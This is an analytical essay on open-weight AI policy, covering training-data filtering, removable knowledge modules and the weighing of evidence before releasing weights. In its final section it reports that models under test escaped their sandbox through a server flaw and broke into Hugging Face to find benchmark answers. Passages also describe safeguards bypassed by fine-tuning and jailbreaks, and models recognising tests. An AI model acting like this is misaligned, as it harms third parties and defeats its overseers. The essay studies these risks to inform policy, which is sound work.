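Alteration by outsiders would be less of a risk if a model had never learned the dangerous material. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so a little retraining can make that knowledge available again. If the knowledge is missing, an outsider has to teach it to the model, which takes more data and computing power.

Removing only some of the biology data from a model's training may do little to limit its ability in biology. OpenAI used only about half of the material in several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. It later compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well on biology.

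O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a more thorough approach. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. A program searched every document for terms associated with the subject. The strictest version of the filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 percent from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored some, so only about 5 percent of that stage's documents were removed. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

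The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

These are the best results so far for a safeguard that survives alteration, but the attack was small. It used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion on which the researchers had trained each model. Retraining such a small model on that much text would cost far less than the million dollars OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend. The models were also weak. The researchers stopped improving the unfiltered model once it answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice test,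 where guessing would get a quarter right. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and this experiment could not test that possibility.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use relevant documents when a user supplied them. A second safeguard, added after training, helped, but no combination they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who cannot find or recognise the right documents themselves, and less useful against experts or when the model can search the web for what it lacks.

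### Training knowledge into removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology that a terrorist would misuse, and a developer that wanted to serve both the researcher and the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method. The team was mainly from AE Studio and included a researcher at Anthropic.

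Researchers added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology text, for example, the virology module always learned from it, while the rest of the network learned from it only part of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collected in the module. After training, a developer can remove the module and keep the rest of the network.

To measure how much knowledge remains, the researchers used a compute ratio:

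**Compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ that model's full training**

A ratio of 1 means the modular model predicts text on a subject as well as a fully trained ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as one that has completed 60 percent of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, the modular model averaged 0.95 on the story types it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one type it was supposed to lose, stories about deadlines, it scored 0.61 and a filtered model scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero, probably because stories about deadlines have much in common with other stories.

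The researchers then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Removing modules again worked about as well as filtering, and one training run could produce five versions of the model with different abilities, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. Removing modules worked better than filtering when the researchers had labelled only some of the sensitive text. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained abilities was wider in larger models. This trend is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than the largest model tested.

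A developer could use this method to publish weights without the cybersecurity module and offer the complete model to approved defenders through a closed service. The developer would have to delete the module from the published file, because anyone could turn a disabled module back on.

There is less evidence that removed abilities stay removed than there is for filtering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore them with only about half a million tokens of text, a six-hundredth of the largest amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker, and expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore even abilities that filtering had removed.

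### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test case

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised at a later stage. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

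Moonshot then measured the effect with its own unpublished test. The model received the source code and compiled program of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. The filtered model succeeded on 81.0 percent of tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts. Constantin also reports that, on the same test, the older Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent.

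Moonshot deserves credit for publishing results with and without filtering, which few developers do. But filtering removed only 9.5 points, about a sixth, of the unfiltered version's 57.2-point improvement over K3.

Even that small effect is uncertain. All four scores are exactly what 17, 19, 7 and 18 successes on a 21-task test would give. The test may have had some multiple of 21 tasks, but if it had only 21, the filtered and unfiltered versions differed by two successes, which could easily be chance. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it with more tasks or check whether the tasks were representative.

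At least two things could explain why filtering achieved less here than in the biology experiments. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so filtering the new material could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming more than biological weapons overlap with everyday text. A model good at finding and fixing faults in code already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Moonshot's figures do not show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

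K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and Martin reports that it refused none of the tasks and needed no modification. The filtering therefore did not keep K3.1 Pro below the level of a closed model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. The filtering may still have had some effect, because AISI did not test the unfiltered version, which might have done even better. The two tests also measure different skills, and a model can be a little worse at exploiting a single flaw but still be good at planning a long attack.

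Neither test measured a worst case. An outsider could retrain the published model on security tasks like those that Moonshot removed. The unfiltered version gives a rough idea of the result, so the more relevant score for a release decision is probably closer to 90.5 percent than to 81.0. A specialist who trained the model only for hacking might get a higher score, and someone with little data might get a much lower one.

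Within about three months of K3's release, Moonshot used further training to raise the model's score on the company's exploit test from 33.3 to 81.0 percent, even with the security material removed. Anyone could have downloaded K3 in July and tried something similar, but hardly anyone outside the leading AI companies could have afforded training on that scale. A worst-case test based on a budget of a few million dollars leaves out those companies, some of which also publish their own models' weights.

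## Demonstrated or predicted harm: how much evidence is enough

Demonstrated harm has already occurred, while predicted harm is expected on the basis of test results and studies of likely attackers. A worst-case test can show that someone could use an altered model to break into a hospital's network, but not that anyone will. Worrying test results are now common and traced cases of serious harm are rare, so a government that accepts predictions as evidence will restrict far more models than one that waits for demonstrated harm.

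### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, American officials were considering measures against Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the White House could impose sanctions on the companies that make them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 24 July, Microsoft published an open letter in which technology companies asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and favoured "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that people find a model's faults faster when many can examine it. They also said that closed models can fail or be breached too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

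Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement from the company. He denied ever having advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among them. He wanted mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

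Amodei also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to prepare. He thought testing should settle such questions.

The two sides agree on more than the quotations suggest. Neither wants a ban, and the signatories praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". They also leave "demonstrated" undefined, so a generous reading could include a successful attack in a laboratory. Amodei did not specify what should happen to a model that fails its tests, and the tests would restrict nobody if failing had no consequences. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that mandatory reviews need a ban on dangerous models that fail them. The sides would disagree most about a model that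 has failed a test but has not yet hurt anyone.

MacCarthy also objected that the American government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He cited Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no sense in testing the closed version rigorously while exempting the open one.

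### Who stands to gain

The first 25 signatories included chipmakers, server manufacturers, cloud operators, software companies and venture funds. James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of them sold access to a leading closed model. That changed when OpenAI and Google joined. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

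Nvidia gains from open models in two ways. Customers who pay less for models may spend more on hardware, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) noted. Nvidia also does not want to depend on a few powerful customers who could design their own chips, according to Lambert's *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had championed open models, resigned in November, and Lambert expects much of Nvidia's funding for them to end.

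Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim. He also supports denying China advanced chips and stopping large-scale distillation, both of which would slow some of Anthropic's rivals. Mandatory testing is less obviously self-serving, because Anthropic's models would have to pass the same tests. However, a large company can bear the cost of testing more easily than a small one.

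Employees do not always share their company's priorities. OpenAI signed the letter against restrictions, but its chief scientist was among 1,324 employees of leading AI companies who asked the American government on 28 July to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Financial interests are a good reason to check these companies' claims, but their arguments may still be right.

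### The case for waiting until harm has occurred

The argument for waiting depends on four premises:

1. Restricting a model is costly.
2. Forecasts of harm have often been wrong.
3. If a model does serious harm, people will notice in time.
4. Once they notice, governments can still act.

Restrictions could harm the businesses, public agencies and developers that use open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent their most important tools from a few companies. By August 2025 developers had shared over 140,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models. The head of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, called a ban on open-weights models "an existential threat to hundreds of companies",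 according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

These are drawbacks of a broad or permanent restriction. Delaying one model by a month has much smaller drawbacks, and requiring test results to be published has smaller ones still. The premise is therefore a good objection to a ban but a poor one to testing.

Forecasts about open models have been wrong in both directions. Little of the harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 occurred. American legislators were later alarmed by Meta's first Llama model and by DeepSeek R1, but nobody has traced a disaster to either. Others have underestimated open models. In March 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, compared an open-weight model with an older closed one and suggested that open models were about two years behind (MIRI 2024). AISI now estimates that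 they are four to seven months behind in hacking.

In April 2026 Anthropic expected that other models would eventually match the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model had similar strengths. They work for Anthropic, so they are not neutral judges of its forecast, but CAISI's results also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind. These few cases suggest that forecasters have overestimated the harm people will do with models and have been slow to anticipate what the models can do. A government that ignored both kinds of forecast would lose useful information about what models can do.

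Investigators often cannot trace the use of a model on a private machine, so serious harm could continue for a long time without anyone linking it to open weights. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting known dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

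Some harms are not preceded by smaller ones. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings about the tenth. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if 28 percent of flights ended in disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty.

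**Acting afterwards.** This premise is roughly true of closed models, since a developer can switch one off for everybody. With open weights, a government that has seen proof of harm can still make the model harder to obtain, stop the next release and strengthen defences, but none of this takes the weights away from criminals who have already downloaded them. MacCarthy argues that an American ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else on the dark web. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

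Proving harm also takes time. If investigators needed six months to trace an attack to an open-weight model and lawmakers needed another year to respond, a rule would take effect 18 months after the attack. Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro in about three months. At that pace, it would release six more models before the rule took effect, and the model that caused the harm would no longer be the most dangerous one available.

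A government that insists on demonstrated harm could reduce this problem by counting harm done with closed models. Closed models reach each level of ability some months before open ones, so an attack with a closed model could justify restricting an equally capable open model before its release. This would require developers of closed models to report misuse promptly. It would also miss many dangers, because the safeguards on closed models prevent attacks that would succeed with open weights.

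### The case for acting on test results

The opposite argument also has four premises:

1. A release is permanent.
2. Tests predict harm.
3. The losses could be very large.
4. Delay is cheap.

Published weights can't be recalled, but the danger from them can shrink as defenders patch their systems. It can also grow, and MIRI warned that people may discover abilities in a model after its release by prompting it in new ways, connecting it to other software or fine-tuning it. Which effect is larger depends on the threat. Defenders can patch a browser in days, but Amodei says they would need years to prepare for a new virus. The permanence of a release is therefore a stronger reason for caution about biology than about software flaws.

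The weakest premise is that higher test scores predict more real-world damage. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders, and investigators have traced so few real break-ins to open-weight models that nobody can check the prediction. Models can also score well by reproducing code from memory, as Irregular found with GLM-5.3.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. MIRI stressed that no test can rule out an ability, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. MIRI cited an early sign of such recognition in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024).

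Other tests measure whether a model will answer dangerous requests, which is little evidence of harm. Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without refusals how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy uses this to illustrate the danger, but the answer alone does not show whether the instructions would work or whether a novice could follow them. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, and the same methods failed against Anthropic's own protected models. These results are useful evidence of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.3, but they do not measure how many people would do so.

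Testing open-weight models can be useful even though anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards, because a worst-case test already assumes the safeguards are gone. This is a better reply to critics who consider such testing pointless than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also remove safeguards from closed models.

Tests are the only direct evidence available about a model before its release. If a test result is bad, a government should raise its estimate of the probability of harm by an amount that depends on how realistic the test was.

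**Large losses.** The NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion without modern AI, so losses on that scale are possible. An AI Frontiers article objects that risk depends on confidence as well as on probability and damage, and that arguments for restriction often rest on speculation. It cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found it unclear whether AI would favour cyber attackers or defenders. The objection has merit, because imagining a large enough disaster can justify almost any restriction. But the article's claim that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" dates from August 2025, before an open-weight model could take over a simulated company network. There is still much less evidence of large losses from public information.

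Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which it gave the model only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview had a clearer benefit. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software before an open-weight model caught up.

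A long delay can use up a new model's lead over its rivals, which may last only a few months. It also keeps the model from security teams outside the group of trusted partners, not just from criminals. A temporary delay can also become permanent. Meta postponed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and then cited "novel safety concerns" when it suggested that it might keep its most capable models closed.

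A delay in one country also achieves little if developers elsewhere publish similar models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation is possible. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that countries should encourage open source, but also called for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

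### A rule for weighing the two mistakes

Both arguments treat one mistake as much worse than the other. Supporters of waiting fear the loss of useful models, and supporters of acting on tests fear a disaster that someone could have prevented. A simple calculation puts both on one scale. It uses four quantities:

- q is the chance that people will do serious harm with a model of this ability;
- L is the loss if they do;
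- e is the share of that harm a restriction would prevent;
- B is the benefit that everyone forgoes if the developer withholds the weights.

If the developer publishes, the expected loss is q × L. If it withholds the weights, the expected loss falls to q × L × (1 − e), but society also loses B. Withholding is the better choice when the harm it prevents is worth more than the benefit it sacrifices:

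**Withhold if q × L × e > B**

The left side is the marginal risk of the release from a single threat. For several threats, an analyst would sum the left sides. The benefit B includes help to defenders, so a model that improves security enough could be worth releasing even if criminals also use it.

Suppose a successful attack would cost $50 billion (L), a restriction would prevent 30 percent of the expected harm (e), and the benefits of the release are worth $200 million (B). The break-even chance is B ÷ (L × e), which is $0.2 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 0.3), or about 1.3 percent. If the chance of serious harm is higher, the developer should withhold the weights. The next table changes one or more of these invented figures at a time.

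| Situation | L | e | B | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $50 billion | 0.30 | $0.2 billion | 1.3% |
| A smaller disaster | $5 billion | 0.30 | $0.2 billion | 13% |
| Rivals will soon publish similar models | $50 billion | 0.05 | $0.2 billion | 8% |
| A much more useful model | $50 billion | 0.30 | $2 billion | 13% |
| A two-month delay that prevents a tenth of the harm | $50 billion | 0.10 | $0.03 billion | 0.6% |

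The amount of evidence a government needs therefore depends on what it wants to do. At a probability of 1 percent, a two-month delay might be reasonable even though withholding the model permanently would not be. Both e and B are hard to estimate, partly because other developers may release similar models. Analysts who have already reduced q because criminals could use another model shouldn't also reduce e for that reason, since that would count the other model twice.

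The example also shows that a good safety record can prove little. An observer would need to see about 220 releases in a row without a disaster to reject a disaster rate of 1.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That assumes every model is equally dangerous and that somebody would notice the harm. Developers have openly released far fewer than 220 models as capable as Kimi K3.

A precise formula can give false confidence in a guess. If half of a government's advisers put q at 0.2 percent and the other half put it at 4 percent, the average is 2.1 percent, so the preventable harm is $315 million and the rule favours withholding. A government that followed AI Frontiers and demanded a minimum level of confidence would publish, because half of its advisers think the danger is small.

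Averaging is reasonable only if both estimates deserve equal weight. If the government gave the alarming estimate less than about 30 percent of the weight, the rule would favour publishing. The demand for confidence makes more sense as a warning against giving much weight to made-up numbers than as a reason to treat an uncertain danger as zero.

### What a test result is worth

When advisers are this divided, a government would benefit from finding out who is right. It can delay the release and test the model, or allow the release and watch for harm. People call both "waiting", but only delaying keeps the weights private in the meantime.

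In the example, the model's benefits exceed the preventable harm by $170 million if it is harmless (q = 0.2 percent), and the preventable harm exceeds the benefits by $400 million if it is dangerous (q = 4 percent). Suppose a test takes two months, which costs a sixth of a year's benefits, or $33 million, if the developer then publishes the weights. Suppose also that acting after proof of harm prevents only a tenth of the harm that withholding the model would have prevented, because copies are already in circulation. The table compares each policy with withholding the weights for good.

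| Policy | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Publish and never restrict | −$115 million |
| Publish, then act once somebody proves harm | −$85 million |
| Withhold for good | $0 |
| Test for two months with a test that is wrong 10% of the time, then decide | +$40 million |
| Test for two months with a perfect test, then decide | +$68 million |

Using the test is better than publishing or withholding models without one, even though it lets through one in ten dangerous models and stops one in ten harmless ones. Most of its advantage comes from giving the government some information before release, which is irreversible.

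The result depends heavily on the share of harm that late action can prevent. If that share were above about one half instead of one tenth, publishing and watching would do better than testing first. A standard of demonstrated harm can therefore be reasonable for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, but unreasonable for an open-weight model of the same ability. By the same calculation, publishing is better when a harm is slow, visible and easy to stop, whoever holds the weights.

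### False alarms

The example assumed that a model was as likely to be dangerous as harmless. If dangerous models are rare, most alarms are false, even with a fairly accurate test.

Suppose that developers submit 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and that the test is again wrong 10 percent of the time. It will catch about 1.8 of the two dangerous models and wrongly flag about 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six alarms are false. Withholding every flagged model would be worse than publishing all 100, because society would gain about $0.7 billion from withholding the dangerous ones and lose about $1.7 billion from withholding the harmless ones.

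A second test of the flagged models changes this. If its errors are independent of the first test's, only about one harmless model fails both, along with 1.6 of the dangerous ones. Withholding these models gains about $650 million and loses about $170 million, not counting the cost of the extra delay. The errors may not be independent, because two similar tests could both wrongly flag a model that has memorised published answers. The second test should therefore work differently, for example by using a private network instead of known software flaws.

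A failed test is thus a better reason to pause and investigate than to withhold a model for good.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Politicians and scholars have had a similar argument about AI regulation in general. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued the same year that if policymakers want to make major commitments, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

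Casper and colleagues replied that such a standard favours whatever is easy to measure or has already happened. They compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics and quoted a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also criticised Bommasani's group because five of its 17 members had ties to AI companies that the original article did not disclose.

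The comparison with tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that anyone is doing so here. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking causes cancer, and tobacco companies were trying to obscure it. With open-weight models, much of the evidence about the most serious harms does not yet exist.

The more useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which limit how the developer does it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

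They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. They respond to the complaint that these measures would lead to stricter rules later by arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded people.

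This argument supports Amodei's call for mandatory testing, but it does not justify a ban on publishing a model's weights, because a ban is a substantive rule. Once a failed test blocks a release, the testing rule becomes substantive too, and a government would need to show that the expected harm of release exceeds the harm of blocking it.

The two camps have moved close together on testing. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group, this time disclosing industry ties, asked governments to encourage tests before release, require large companies to reveal more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They too warned that industries had used uncertainty to block action. AI Frontiers opposes precaution. It compares restrictions on AI with restrictions on groceries, which nobody would accept without specific evidence of harm, though groceries do carry labels.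 But it would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release if one proved necessary, with the results going to bodies such as CAISI and AISI.

The camps still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. MIRI would allow a developer to publish weights only if it could be confident that doing so would cause no significant harm. In 2024, MIRI thought that existing models probably posed no catastrophic risk, but it wanted to set a precedent for later ones. The US agency it was advising chose to monitor open models instead.

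Each standard works badly when the evidence is unclear. AI Frontiers' default would allow the release of a model with a 5 percent chance of contributing to a $50 billion disaster if nobody could establish that figure with confidence. MIRI's would block a very useful model because nobody can prove that it lacks a dangerous ability. The decision rule avoids both results, but only if the two sides can agree on rough numbers.

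Bommasani's group suggested proceeding without that agreement by deciding in advance which evidence will lead to which response. Someone who expects open-weight models to remain harmless and someone who expects a disaster within a year could both accept, for example, that a model able to take over a well-defended network should go to defenders three months before its weights are public. The optimist could accept the rule because they expect it never to apply, and the pessimist because it would be in place before such a model arrived.

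## What a restriction costs and how much harm it prevents

To apply the decision rule, a government must estimate what society loses when a developer withholds a model's weights and how much of the expected harm withholding them prevents. Both are hard to estimate because nobody has put a monetary value on most of the losses, and the harm prevented depends on what criminals and foreign developers do instead.

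### What society would give up

| Benefit of open weights | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper use | The price difference from a similar closed model, times the amount of use | Nobody records use on private machines |
| Competition | Changes in closed models' prices after an open release | Better chips and methods also lower prices |
| Privacy | Confidential data that people process on their own machines, and the cost of a leak | Leaks that never happened leave no record |
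| Independence from foreign suppliers | Services that would stop if a supplier cut off access, and the time needed to replace it | Few organisations test this in advance |
| Outside safety research | Studies that needed the weights, and what developers changed as a result | One finding may matter more than a hundred others |
| Use under repressive governments | People running private copies where the state blocks or watches hosted services | Users have good reason to hide |

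Lower prices for users are the only benefit of open release that has been estimated in detail. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. Any company may host an open model, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much the price difference costs users in a year. They studied OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models and handles just under 1 percent of the market. They looked for users who paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. If all such users across the market had switched, they would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70 percent of total spending. With other estimates of the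 market's size, the savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Users did not save that money, so a restriction could not have taken it from them in 2025. A better measure of the immediate cost is the extra amount that people already using open models would have paid for closed ones, which Nagle and Yue estimate at $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. At that rate, losing every open model for two months would have cost users $58 million to $205 million. Withholding a single new model would have cost less, because users could have kept the older ones.

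Both estimates leave out use on private machines, fine-tuned models and what people learn by studying the weights. Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the larger one also excludes the cost of switching. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

The savings are probably much larger now. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 and 23 percent in July. Weekly traffic through all other models rose from about 2.9 trillion tokens to 44.8 trillion. Some of those other models are also closed, and people who use OpenRouter switch models more readily than most users.

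But the most capable open models are not always cheap. Running Kimi K3 through a standard set of tests cost $2,437, 29 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 percent less than Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker closed model, cost $640. A restriction on only the strongest open models might therefore cost users less than the average price difference suggests.

Open models can also save money for people who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open alternative limits what closed providers can charge, even if no customer leaves. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Investment has not collapsed so far. Taboga found that use of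 the four companies' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Nobody knows how much the companies would have invested without open competitors. People who want AI to advance more slowly would see lower investment as a benefit.

Estimates for the whole economy are much less direct. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a study projecting that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national incomes in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies measure open-weight AI itself. Ordinary open-source software is a poor proxy for open-weight AI, because running a large model requires costly chips.

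Independence matters most to organisations that cannot build their own models. Governments and universities can adapt an open model to local languages and laws, as an article in Just Security notes, and can keep using their copy if the supplier withdraws. But they still depend on the developer for better versions. Running a Chinese model privately keeps data away from its developer but does not remove any flaw hidden in the weights.

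Open weights help safety researchers mainly by letting them retrain a model and examine its internal workings. The persuasion experiments on Llama, for example, needed the weights for fine-tuning. Open weights also give people under repressive governments more privacy, though a Chinese model may repeat official censorship. Others can partly fix this by retraining the model, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek R1 in 2025. Repressive governments can also download the weights and use them for surveillance, and no developer can cut off their access.

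### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company's staff used an open-weight model to investigate after closed models blocked their requests. This is the best-documented example of open weights helping a defender during a real attack.

The attack began by accident at OpenAI. Staff were testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with the usual filters off and the models' refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the models could install software only through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to get out of the test environment, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers to the test.

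Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and that the intruder then collected passwords and keys and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI monitoring flagged the activity. Staff had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack.

Hugging Face staff first sent the material through the providers' interfaces to leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The model finished in hours work that would usually take days, and neither the attacker's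 data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," said Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The company was more cautious in its disclosure. It said the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

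Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had failed it. This is a fair objection to a blanket ban, but it is slightly overstated because the company could have tried an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. Nobody has reported whether that would have been good enough.

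Closed developers can also reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Advance approval works for organisations that apply early and pass the checks, but a small company may not think to apply until it is under attack.

The case is weaker evidence for releasing models with the strongest hacking skills, because reading a log requires much less skill than planning an intrusion. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that independent tests found GLM-5.2 competitive at specific tasks in detecting flaws and investigating incidents, but did not show that it matched Anthropic's Mythos models at writing exploits. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 completed none of the long attack scenarios. A government could therefore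 have allowed the release of a model like GLM-5.2 and still held back a more dangerous one.

No limit on open weights would have prevented this attack either, since closed models carried it out while their developer was testing them. The programmer antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen the same way, inside a leading laboratory, and considers open weights the mildest AI risk. One accident is not enough evidence to establish that ranking. The models were dangerous partly because OpenAI had weakened their safeguards, and anyone can permanently weaken the safeguards of an open-weight model.

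### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

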